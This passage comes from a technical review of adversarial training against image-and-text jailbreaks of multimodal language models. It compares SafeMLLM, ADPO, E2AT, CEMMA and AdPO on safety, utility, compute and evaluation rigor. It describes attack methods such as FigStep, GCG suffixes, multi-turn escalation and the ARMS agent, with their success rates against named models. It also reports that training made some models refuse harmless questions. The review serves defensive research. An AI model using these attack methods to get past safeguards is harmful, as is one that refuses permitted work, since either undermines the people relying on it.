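| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 75.1 | 67.1 | 27.0 | 89.4 | 32.5 |

Abstention makes the classifier much more robust against an attacker who ignores CLIP. When the attacker targets both CLIP and the classifier, abstention adds only four to six points to an adversarially trained classifier, and most of the remaining robustness on CIFAR-10 comes from the adversarial training. Abstention also lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images by eight points.

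Disagreement between image and text would help detect only some perturbation-based jailbreaks. A FigStep image shows what it appears to show, so two models that read it correctly would agree, and the system would have no reason to abstain.

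## What does the training cost in normal performance and computing?

Adversarial training can harm ordinary performance in two ways. A model that learns to respond the same way to an image and its altered copy becomes less sensitive to small pixel differences, including some that carry real detail, such as small print. Training on refusals can also make the model refuse harmless questions.

Losing image detail should lower the model's scores on captioning and on reading text in images. Refusing more often should lower its scores on open-ended questions, where a refusal gets almost no credit. Multiple-choice tests are less likely to show either problem, because the model only has to pick an option and can often do so without fine detail.

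### ADPO's losses

Weng and colleagues tested ADPO on MMStar, OCRBench, MM-Vet and LLaVABench. MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions. OCRBench has 1,000 questions about text in images and is scored by the number of correct answers. LLaVABench has 60 open questions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference. The table gives scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B before the slash and LLaVA-1.6-7B after it.

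| Training | MMStar | OCRBench | MM-Vet | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 / 37.9 | 202 / 500 | 29.9 / 43.1 | 59.5 / 66.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7 / 38.2 | 201 / 501 | 28.6 / 40.0 | 53.6 / 58.6 |
| DPO | 33.9 / 38.1 | 198 / 489 | 28.9 / 38.3 | 54.4 / 59.1 |
| AR-DPO | 34.1 / 37.7 | 187 / 436 | 23.3 / 38.0 | 47.7 / 50.5 |
| AT-DPO | 33.4 / 36.9 | 193 / 448 | 28.9 / 38.9 | 51.6 / 58.2 |
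| ADPO | 33.7 / 36.9 | 184 / 433 | 24.2 / 37.6 | 48.2 / 50.9 |

The MMStar score barely changed, but guessing among four options would score about 25%, so LLaVA-1.5's score had little room to fall. The other scores fell considerably. Weng and colleagues call this a "slight trade-off", although LLaVA-1.6 lost nearly a quarter of its LLaVABench score.

Ordinary DPO lowers most of these scores too. Subtracting its loss from ADPO's gives an estimate of what the adversarial part costs.

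| Benchmark | Loss from DPO | Further loss with ADPO |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | 4 / 11 | 14 / 56 |
| MM-Vet | 1.0 / 4.8 | 4.7 / 0.7 |
| LLaVABench | 5.1 / 7.7 | 6.2 / 8.2 |

The adversarial part of the training accounts for about four-fifths of the drop in score on OCRBench and half of the drop on LLaVABench. On MM-Vet, it accounts for most of the drop for LLaVA-1.5 and hardly any for LLaVA-1.6. These shares come from comparing ADPO with DPO and are only approximate, because ADPO also had a looser limit on drift on LLaVA-1.5.

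The two halves of ADPO seem to hurt performance in different ways. With LLaVA-1.6, AT-DPO, which attacks the image during preference training, scored 41 points below DPO on OCRBench but less than one point below it on LLaVABench. AR-DPO, which adds an adversarially trained reference model, scored much lower than DPO on both. Training on attacked images may therefore make the model worse at reading visual detail, while the second stage of refusal training seems to make its open-ended answers worse.

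The MM-Vet results support the second half of this explanation. When Weng and colleagues perturbed LLaVA-1.5's internal layers instead of the pixels, all three adversarial methods scored within a point of their pixel versions. Distorted pixels are therefore probably not the main cause of the MM-Vet loss. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model became more conservative.

Avoiding retraining doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, since AdaShield's adaptive prompts halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score in one test.

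### The smaller losses reported for SafeMLLM and E2AT

In the first release of SafeMLLM, Yin and colleagues report almost no loss in normal performance. MM-Vet scores rose on five of their six models and fell by 0.7 points on the sixth, and the average rose from 28.1 to 29.3. LLaVA-7B's score rose from 32.2 to 32.5 with SafeMLLM but fell to 30.1 with VLGuard fine-tuning.

SafeMLLM plausibly reduces visual performance only slightly, because its attacks contain no images and its training doesn't change the encoder. But the ordinary examples in the training also raise the average score. They come from LLaVA's own data and probably taught the other models something new. InstructBLIP-13B's writing score rose from 10.4 to 26.1. InstructBLIP-7B's writing score rose by a similar amount, so the average hid a large drop in its score for reading text, from 22.6 to 13.5.

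A model trained on the ordinary examples alone would separate these effects. The ARMS experiments included such a model, but SafeMLLM's did not.

Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo grade answers to 100 image questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and again found little change. These questions come from the same dataset as the ordinary training examples, though the two sets don't overlap. The test therefore shows that the model kept the skills it had just been trained on, but is weaker evidence about its performance on other tasks.

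Lu and colleagues claim that E2AT lowers accuracy by only 1%, but the effect varied widely between models on LLaVABench. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points for LLaVA and fell by 0.7 points for Bunny and 3.5 points for mPLUG-Owl2.

The result for Bunny may also combine figures from two versions of the model. The reported accuracy of 54.7% matches the version after one pass over the training data, while the near-zero ASR matches the version after two or three passes. Accuracy was 55.4% before training, 52.7% after two passes and 51.3% after three. If so, the version with near-zero ASR lost about three or four percentage points.

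In the one-pass experiments on Bunny, training with the strongest combined image and suffix search gave the lowest attack success rate, 2%, but also the lowest accuracy, 48.6%. Training with image search alone gave 51.3% accuracy.

The wording of the refusals made a larger difference. LLaVA scored 50.5% when Lu and colleagues trained it on one fixed apology and 57.7% when they used varied answers from GPT-4. The model trained on the fixed apology often gave it in reply to legitimate questions. But FigStep never succeeded against that model, while it succeeded 18% of the time against the one trained on varied answers. ADPO's main experiments also used a single stock apology, which may explain part of its larger loss.

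### How small a loss could the tests detect?

Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 29.9 on MM-Vet in Weng and colleagues' test and 32.2 in Yin and colleagues' test. This 2.3-point difference is larger than most of the changes reported for SafeMLLM.

Comparing two models on the same questions with the same grader reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose the score on each question has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the scores of the original and trained models have a correlation of 0.7. Over MM-Vet's 218 questions, the standard error of the difference is

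$$\frac{0.45\times\sqrt{2\times(1-0.7)}}{\sqrt{218}}\approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 points. A true loss of four points could therefore easily go unnoticed. Measuring the difference to within one point either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 4,700 questions.

LLaVABench is even less precise, with only 60 questions. SafeMLLM's results make a large loss on LLaVA unlikely, especially since both LLaVA models did slightly better after training, but they don't rule out a small one. E2AT's 1% difference is far too small for LLaVABench to measure. ADPO's losses are more convincing because they appear on several benchmarks and on both models, and the 67-point drop on OCRBench is too large to be chance.

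### Visual detail in retrained encoders

TeCoA, FARE and AdPO retrain only the image encoder and use no refusals, so any loss in normal performance should be mainly visual. Liu and colleagues tested all three in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 unaltered images per dataset. Their 2025 release also includes encoders trained with pixel changes limited to 4/255. The two question sets are TextVQA, which covers text in images, and VQAv2, which is more general.

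| Encoder | Training limit | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 98.4 | 57.1 | 24.1 | 66.9 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 88.3 | 48.6 | 20.7 | 63.2 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 | 71.1 | 31.9 | 71.7 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 102.4 | 61.6 | 27.6 | 68.3 |
| AdPO, 2025 | 2/255 | 114.3 | 73.8 | 32.2 | 71.9 |
| AdPO, 2025 | 4/255 | 109.2 | 65.7 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
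| AdPO, 2026 | 2/255 | 115.3 | 75.9 | 35.5 | 73.6 |

Reading text in images suffered more than general question answering. At 2/255, TeCoA lost 35% of the original TextVQA score but only 10% of the VQAv2 score, while FARE lost 14% and 4% respectively. This pattern would be expected if the encoder discards fine detail. But the damage can go beyond detail. With TeCoA, the model described an unaltered photograph of a sandwich and fries as a motorcycle parked by a fence.

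Every encoder trained at both limits did worse on clean images when trained at 4/255. FARE's loss on TextVQA nearly doubled, to 26%. The evidence from E2AT is much weaker. Lu and colleagues report accuracies of 52.9%, 57.7% and 52.4% for training limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, but elsewhere they give 53% for what appears to be the same 8/255 model. If 53% is correct, the limit makes hardly any difference.

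With the 2026 version of AdPO, LLaVA lost at most 1.6 points on any of the four tests, a drop that could be chance with 500 images. Among newer models, Qwen2.5-VL's TextVQA score went from 79.3 to 79.2 with AdPO and to 65.1 with FARE, while InternVL3.5's went from 78.2 to 79.0 with AdPO and to 62.4 with FARE. But the small model that Liu and colleagues used for training lost 4.3 points on VQAv2 with AdPO.

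These AdPO results are the best evidence that a model can become robust to altered images without losing much visual detail. Performance can fall much further when the encoder and the training are poorly matched. Malik and colleagues' adversarial training with ordinary CLIP, for example, nearly halved the caption score on clean images.

### Mixing in ordinary examples

SafeMLLM, E2AT and ADPO all mix ordinary questions into their training so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

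Yin and colleagues tested this remedy by removing the utility loss from SafeMLLM and having GPT-4 Turbo grade the model's answers to their 100 ordinary questions.

| Model | With utility loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v4-13B | 6.81 | 2.10 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 7.34 | 1.97 |
| LLaVA-13B | 7.45 | 7.29 |

Without the utility loss, the models often refused harmless questions, and the grader scored these refusals 1 or 2. If refusals alone caused the fall in MiniGPT-v4's score, and its other answers still averaged 6.81, the model must have refused at least 80% of the questions.

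LLaVA hardly needed the utility loss in this test. This may be because it had already trained on many questions of this kind, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Including ordinary examples in training doesn't fully prevent losses in normal performance. On LLaVA-1.5, ADPO's reference model was trained with ordinary examples weighted 30 times as heavily as attacked ones, but ADPO still lost more normal performance than AT-DPO, which uses an ordinary reference model.

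### The computing cost of a gradient search

Let C be the cost of running a batch of examples forward through the model and then backward to compute gradients. Ordinary fine-tuning costs C per update. A search of M steps adds M such passes, so each update costs

$$(M+1)\,C$$

SafeMLLM uses M = 40, so each round takes 42 passes, 41 for the harmful requests and one for the ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on the same data takes two passes per round. Over 250 rounds, SafeMLLM takes 10,500 passes instead of 500.

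The time per pass depends on the length of the input. If a request and its target answer take 50 tokens, the model processes 66 positions with SafeMLLM's two blocks of eight embeddings. With a real image and one block, it processes 50 + 576 + 8 = 634 positions, not counting the encoder's work.

Yin and colleagues measured the time and memory used by three methods: SafeMLLM, a version of it with a real image, and a search inside the language model's layers with an image present. The table gives the averages for one round of search and update.

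| Search | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 21 s, 30 GB | 39 s, 57 GB |
| Internal layers | 56 s, 32 GB | 192 s, 64 GB |
| Image pixels | 84 s, 33 GB | 264 s, 66 GB |

The embedding search saves much more time than memory, because the model's weights take up most of the memory in every version. At these speeds, 250 rounds on LLaVA-13B would take 2.7 hours with embeddings and 18 hours with pixels. Yin and colleagues report that each complete training run took about four hours on one A100 GPU. The slower searches did not clearly improve protection.

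Pixel search takes more compute when a model uses more visual tokens. Weng and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.6 can turn an image into 2,880 tokens, five times as many as LLaVA-1.5. ADPO limits its total compute by using only 200 harmful pairs. On LLaVA-1.5, it goes through them twice for the reference model and five times for preference training, for a total of 1,400 searches.

Searching among real tokens also takes a lot of computing, in this case because GCG has to test so many candidate swaps. With 256 candidates per iteration, for example, even the 20 iterations in E2AT would need 5,120 forward passes for a single suffix.

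AdPO's search runs only through the image encoder, which is much smaller than the language model, but it covers far more data. Ten search steps on each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, repeated for two epochs, come to about 26 million image passes. The language model is still needed to generate the descriptions and compute the loss, and AdPO reduces the computation for these steps by using a small model during training.

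### What low-rank adapters save

SafeMLLM and ADPO both use LoRA, which trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix and adds their product to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training changes 16.8 million numbers. With the rank of 128 used for ADPO, B is 4,096 × 128 and A is 128 × 4,096, so LoRA trains about 1.05 million numbers, or 6% as many.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Adam, a common optimiser, stores two running averages for every weight it trains. At four bytes each, these averages would take 56 GB if all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model were trained. LoRA avoids most of this by training far fewer weights. It does little to speed up the search, because every search step still has to pass through the whole model.

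### Gradient steps compared with attacker and judge queries

A black-box search replaces gradient steps with text from the attacker, the target and the judge. As a rough example, suppose all three models are the same size and together process 3,000 tokens per attempt. With the weights fixed, a backward pass costs about as much as a forward one, so the comparison for one request is:

| Search | Calculation | Token passes |
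|---|---|---|
| 40 steps on embeddings | 40 × 66 × 2 | 5,280 |
| 40 steps on image pixels | 40 × 634 × 2 | 50,720 |
| One attempt with attacker and judge | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 attempts with attacker and judge | 30 × 3,000 | 90,000 |

An embedding search then takes about as much computing as two attempts, and a pixel search about as much as 17. An ARMS agent that used all of its 30 steps, with one attempt per step, would take more than either. The true gap could be larger because the attacker and judge are often bigger than the target. Hosted models also add a fee for every query. Generation is slow because the models produce one token at a time, although a developer can run many requests in parallel.

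A developer can save some of this computing by reusing the attacks that the search finds. SafeMLLM discards its embeddings after every round, but a developer can archive readable attacks and use them to train several models. Reuse saves less in full adversarial training, because each update may make old attacks ineffective, and the developer then has to search for new ones.

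## Does the protection hold against attacks outside the training search?

Attackers choose their inputs after the developer finishes training, so a low attack success rate is useful only if it holds for inputs that the training search never produced. Published tests cover new requests and new kinds of attack fairly well, but they rarely cover conversations and don't include attacks designed to defeat the specific defence being tested.

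### Four steps away from training

An attack can differ from the training attacks in four ways, which correspond to different parts of the min-max formula.

The attacker may make a request that was not in the training data D. For example, a model trained on requests about malware and fraud may receive one about forged documents.

An attacker may change the input in a way the training search did not try. For a model trained only on small pixel changes, a request printed in the image is one such change, because it lies outside Δ.

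The request may come in a new format, such as a conversation of several turns, a video or an audio recording. The input x then has a different structure from anything in training.

Finally, the attacker may keep a familiar request and method but run the search again on the finished model. This is often the hardest case for the defender, even though it seems to differ least from training, because the weights θ can no longer change and the attacker can search far longer than the developer could in each training round. SafeMLLM's training search takes 40 steps, while an attacker who needs only one working image can take thousands.

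The table shows which steps the published tests reach. It includes the model that Chen and colleagues trained on the ARMS dataset.

| Method | New requests | New attack methods | New channels | New search on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMLLM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, images and text |
| ADPO | Yes, partly from the same collection | Yes, typed jailbreaks | No | Yes, images |
| E2AT | Probably | Yes | No | Yes, images and text |
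| CEMMA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training on ARMS data | Unclear | Yes | No, training included conversations | Yes, without gradients |

SafeMLLM is tested on the widest range of attack methods not used in training, since it trains on free embeddings instead of real attack images or suffixes. ADPO's training includes printed requests, which FigStep also uses, so the typed jailbreaks are a better test of how ADPO handles new methods.

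CEMMA has a gap in the last column because its algorithm ends with a model update. Shi and colleagues tested the final model on fixed sets of prompts but never ran the evolutionary search on it. One more generation of attacks would have shown whether the search could still find weaknesses. They also list HADES among the outside tests but give no result for it in the breakdown by attack type.

### What a zero means in a small test

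Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each request. The chance that n independent requests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p for which this chance is still 5% is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A zero therefore rules out rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

| Requests, none successful | Highest plausible rate | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | CEMMA on FigStep (size inferred from the percentages) |
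| 40 | 7.2% | SafeMLLM on VAA |
| 50 | 5.8% | SafeMLLM on FigStep |
| 100 | 3.0% | SafeMLLM on GCG |
| 162 | 1.8% | SafeMLLM on MM-SafetyBench |
| 200 | 1.5% | ADPO on white-box image attacks |

Even a 3% attack success rate can be high if the attacker can retry. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, at least one of ten succeeds 26% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds 95% of the time. But attempts at the same request may not be independent. If 3% of requests always get through and the rest never do, retrying a request doesn't help. Testing each request once would give a rate of about 3% in both cases, so a good test makes several attempts at each.

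The number of searches matters as well as the number of requests. Yin and colleagues used a single GCG suffix for all 100 test questions, so if the search found a poor suffix, all 100 attempts could fail for that reason. The 3% limit applies only to that suffix, and another search might find a much better one. The same is true of the single image in their ImgJP test.

AutoDAN and the per-request image attack in ADPO run a separate search for each request, so a low ASR against them is more informative. For GCG, the stronger evidence is that SafeMLLM had an ASR of zero on all six models, which means that six separate searches failed. But six failures alone would be consistent with searches that succeed up to 39% of the time.

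### How a weak attack flatters a defence

An attack can fail because it stops too early. FARE lost two-thirds of its apparent robustness when Malik and colleagues replaced a single 100-step run with a stronger attack.

Misleading gradients can have the same effect. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the model's input unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no search direction. Harmful inputs may still exist, but this search can't find them. Training can also make the loss nearly flat around the training images while it rises steeply further away.

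An attack may also have the wrong goal. Many are designed to make the answer begin with a compliant phrase. A model that has learned to avoid such phrases may resist these attacks and still give harmful information in an answer that begins differently.

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had reported very low attack success, once they designed attacks for those particular defences. A convincing adaptive test therefore has several parts:

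1. The tester runs a new search on the final weights, with full knowledge of the training method and of any defence prompt or filter.
2. The attack succeeds almost every time on the undefended model, which shows that it works.
3. The tester increases the number of steps and random starting points until the success rate stops rising.
4. At least one attack has a goal chosen to get around the loss used in training.
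5. At least one attack uses no gradients. If it beats the gradient attack under the same limits, the gradients are probably misleading.
6. A judge reads the complete answers, and the tester reports success after several attempts as well as after one.
7. The tester applies the same search to harmless requests, to check that the model doesn't simply refuse every altered input.

The evaluation of SafeMLLM meets some of these conditions. Yin and colleagues ran four white-box attacks on the trained weights, and two of them differ usefully from the training search, VAA in its goal and AutoDAN in its method. But the researchers kept the attacks' published settings, such as 100 steps for ImgJP, and some of the attacks were not very strong even against the undefended LLaVA-7B, where GCG failed on 38% of requests and ImgJP on 25%.

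ADPO's per-request image attack better meets the second condition on LLaVA-1.5, where it succeeded 84% of the time before training. On Qwen2-VL it succeeded only 30% of the time before training, so the drop to 1.5% after ADPO training is less impressive. The attack is a fair but narrow test of renewed search because it resembles ADPO's own training search, which also uses PGD to make a harmful answer more likely.

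E2AT has the strongest baseline, because the GCG and AutoDAN attacks that Lu and colleagues used almost always succeed against the undefended LLaVA. However, they tested only one model, and E2AT's training already included short GCG searches. CEMMA does not meet the first condition.

None of the four therefore meets the whole standard. It is reasonable to conclude that SafeMLLM, ADPO and E2AT make existing attacks much less effective when someone reruns them. How long the models would resist a skilled attacker who studies the defence remains unknown.

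The ARMS experiment shows that testing with only one attack can make a model look much safer than it is. On StrongReject, SI-Attack got nothing harmful from the fine-tuned InternVL3-38B, while the ARMS agent still reached about 70% of the maximum harm score.

### Conversations, video and sound

SafeMLLM, ADPO, E2AT and CEMMA train on single messages. In a conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier answers, which can make a harmful request look like the next step in a task it has already started.

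*Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with images from MM-SafetyBench. The attack starts with a harmless question about the image and reaches the harmful request in the third turn. It succeeded 77.3% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 12.3% for a single-turn attack with the same kind of image. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded 82.3% of the time. The success rate rose between the second and third turns on all five models tested.

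The advantage over other one-turn attacks is less certain. Das and colleagues list a 68.6% success rate for SI-Attack on GPT-4o, but they copied that figure from another paper. They also scored their own attack by the higher of two judges' ratings, which tends to raise its success rate.

They did not test an adversarially trained model. The nearest evidence is that training on ARMS data made X-Teaming's text conversation attacks much less effective, but those data also include conversations. This suggests that developers can train models to resist attacks through conversation, but it doesn't show that protection learned from single messages extends to them.

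There is even less evidence for video and sound. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video, but only four specifically target video and only nine involve audio. Yin and colleagues warn that SafeMLLM may be ineffective against video or audio attacks. A developer who adds video to a protected model should treat its resistance to video attacks as untested, even if the model processes each frame with the same image encoder.

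### Do results on small open models carry over?

SafeMLLM's tests use only models released in 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. E2AT's main tests use models of a similar age. ADPO's later tests add Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and Qwen2.5-VL, and CEMMA's include Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025. Even these newer models are small compared with the leading models of late 2026.

Newer models are often harder to attack with old methods, which leaves less for training to improve. In Shi and colleagues' test, before any defence, FigStep succeeded 92% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 31% on Qwen3-VL-8B. But a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist others. Mirror, another printed-text attack, succeeded 91% of the time on Qwen3-VL. Better reading and reasoning can let a newer model understand a disguised request that an older one would have misread.

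Making a model larger doesn't seem to be enough to protect it. Chen and colleagues used ARMS to attack four versions of InternVL3, from 2 to 38 billion weights, and it scored above 87% on every one.

They also attacked hosted models. The table compares ARMS with fixed and adaptive attacks on one of them, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (2025). The StrongReject and JailbreakV columns give average harm scores, and the last column gives the percentage of requests based on US financial rules that received the highest harm rating.

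| Attack on Claude 4 Sonnet | StrongReject | JailbreakV | Financial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| FigStep | 1.7 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| QR | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| SI-Attack | 43.3 | 56.2 | 38.8 |
| X-Teaming | 57.7 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| ARMS | 93.3 | 73.8 | 91.3 |

The model looks almost completely safe on FigStep and QR, the most common tests in this field. But ARMS's attack success rate exceeded 90% on three of the six sets of requests Chen and colleagues used, including a web security set that the table omits.

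ARMS gets up to 30 steps per request, so part of its advantage comes from making more attempts. To estimate how much, Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by applying every attack in ARMS's library to each request and keeping the highest score. This gave 84.0% on StrongReject, compared with 95.2% for ARMS. Most of the success therefore came from having many methods, and refining and combining them added another 11 points. A defence that stops each known method separately could still fail against combinations.

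### What human attackers found

People can adapt too. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Limits of Safety*, report that 86 teams entered the 2025 ATLAS challenge to write image-and-text jailbreaks for models with ordinary safety training. In the first phase, the teams had three weeks and white-box access to two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. The organisers supplied 180 harmful requests, and the best team's attacks succeeded 97% of the time.

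The top 20 teams then received new, harder requests and a third model that they could not inspect. The average of the listed scores fell from 75% to 61%. The ranking also changed considerably, which can happen when attacks, like defences, are fitted too closely to the examples their designers used. The first-phase winner dropped from 97% to 66%, while a team that had scored 67% won the second phase with 93.6%.

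The winning score also gives a rough idea of how well those attacks transferred. If it is a plain average over the three models, the winning team's attacks succeeded at least 81% of the time on the hidden model, even if they all worked on both open models. Many of the strongest entries used readable images and ordinary-looking text, although the first phase had given teams the gradients needed for perturbation attacks. This is a reason for defenders to train on attacks with readable content as well as on pixel changes. The challenge didn't test adversarially trained models, so it measures what attackers can do rather than how well this kind of training holds up.

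But images aren't always the weaker route. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) had 26 experienced testers write 363 image-and-text prompts and a text-only equivalent of each. People then rated the answers of four commercial models on a five-point scale. The team later sent the same prompts to the models' successors. The table gives the percentage of ratings of at least mild harm, with image-and-text prompts before the slash and text-only prompts after it.

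| Developer | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 8 / 30 | GPT-5: 27 / 26 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 7 / 14 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19 / 20 |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 61 / 64 | Pixtral Large: 50 / 60 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 45 / 32 | Qwen Omni: 35 / 33 |

Text-only prompts worked better than the versions with images against three of the four earlier models. Among the successors, they had a clear advantage only against Pixtral Large. Annotators rated 15% of GPT-4o's answers to text-only prompts as very or extremely harmful, but only 3% of its answers to the versions with images. Hardening a model only against image attacks may therefore leave it vulnerable to easier text-only attacks, as happened with ADPO's AT-DPO variant on typed jailbreaks.

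GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced more answers that annotators considered harmful than the models they replaced, partly because the newer models refused outright less often. This is surprising because testers could revise prompts that the earlier models had refused, so the set was, if anything, tuned to those models. A different group of annotators rated the successors, and the ratings include mild harm, so changes of a few points may mean little. GPT-5's rise from 8% to 27% on images is harder to dismiss. A developer can't assume that resistance measured on one version will survive the next round of training.

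### What developers report about their own models

Large developers train deployed models on automatically found attacks, but their published accounts mostly concern prompt injection. In 2025, Google described fine-tuning Gemini on automatically generated injections, hidden as text in material such as emails. Anthropic described training Claude to ignore instructions planted in simulated web pages, and said it also used classifiers that look for manipulated images and hidden text. It reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5's browser agent about 1% of the time, which it said was still a meaningful risk.

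OpenAI reported in late 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser, then trained the agent on the attacks the attacker found. OpenAI's later GPT-Red system extended the approach to several defenders and to some image-only attacks.

These accounts show that search-based training is practical at the scale of deployed models, but they are weaker evidence about image jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the model can compare the planted instruction with the user's legitimate task, whereas in a jailbreak the harmful request comes from the user, so the model has to judge the request itself.
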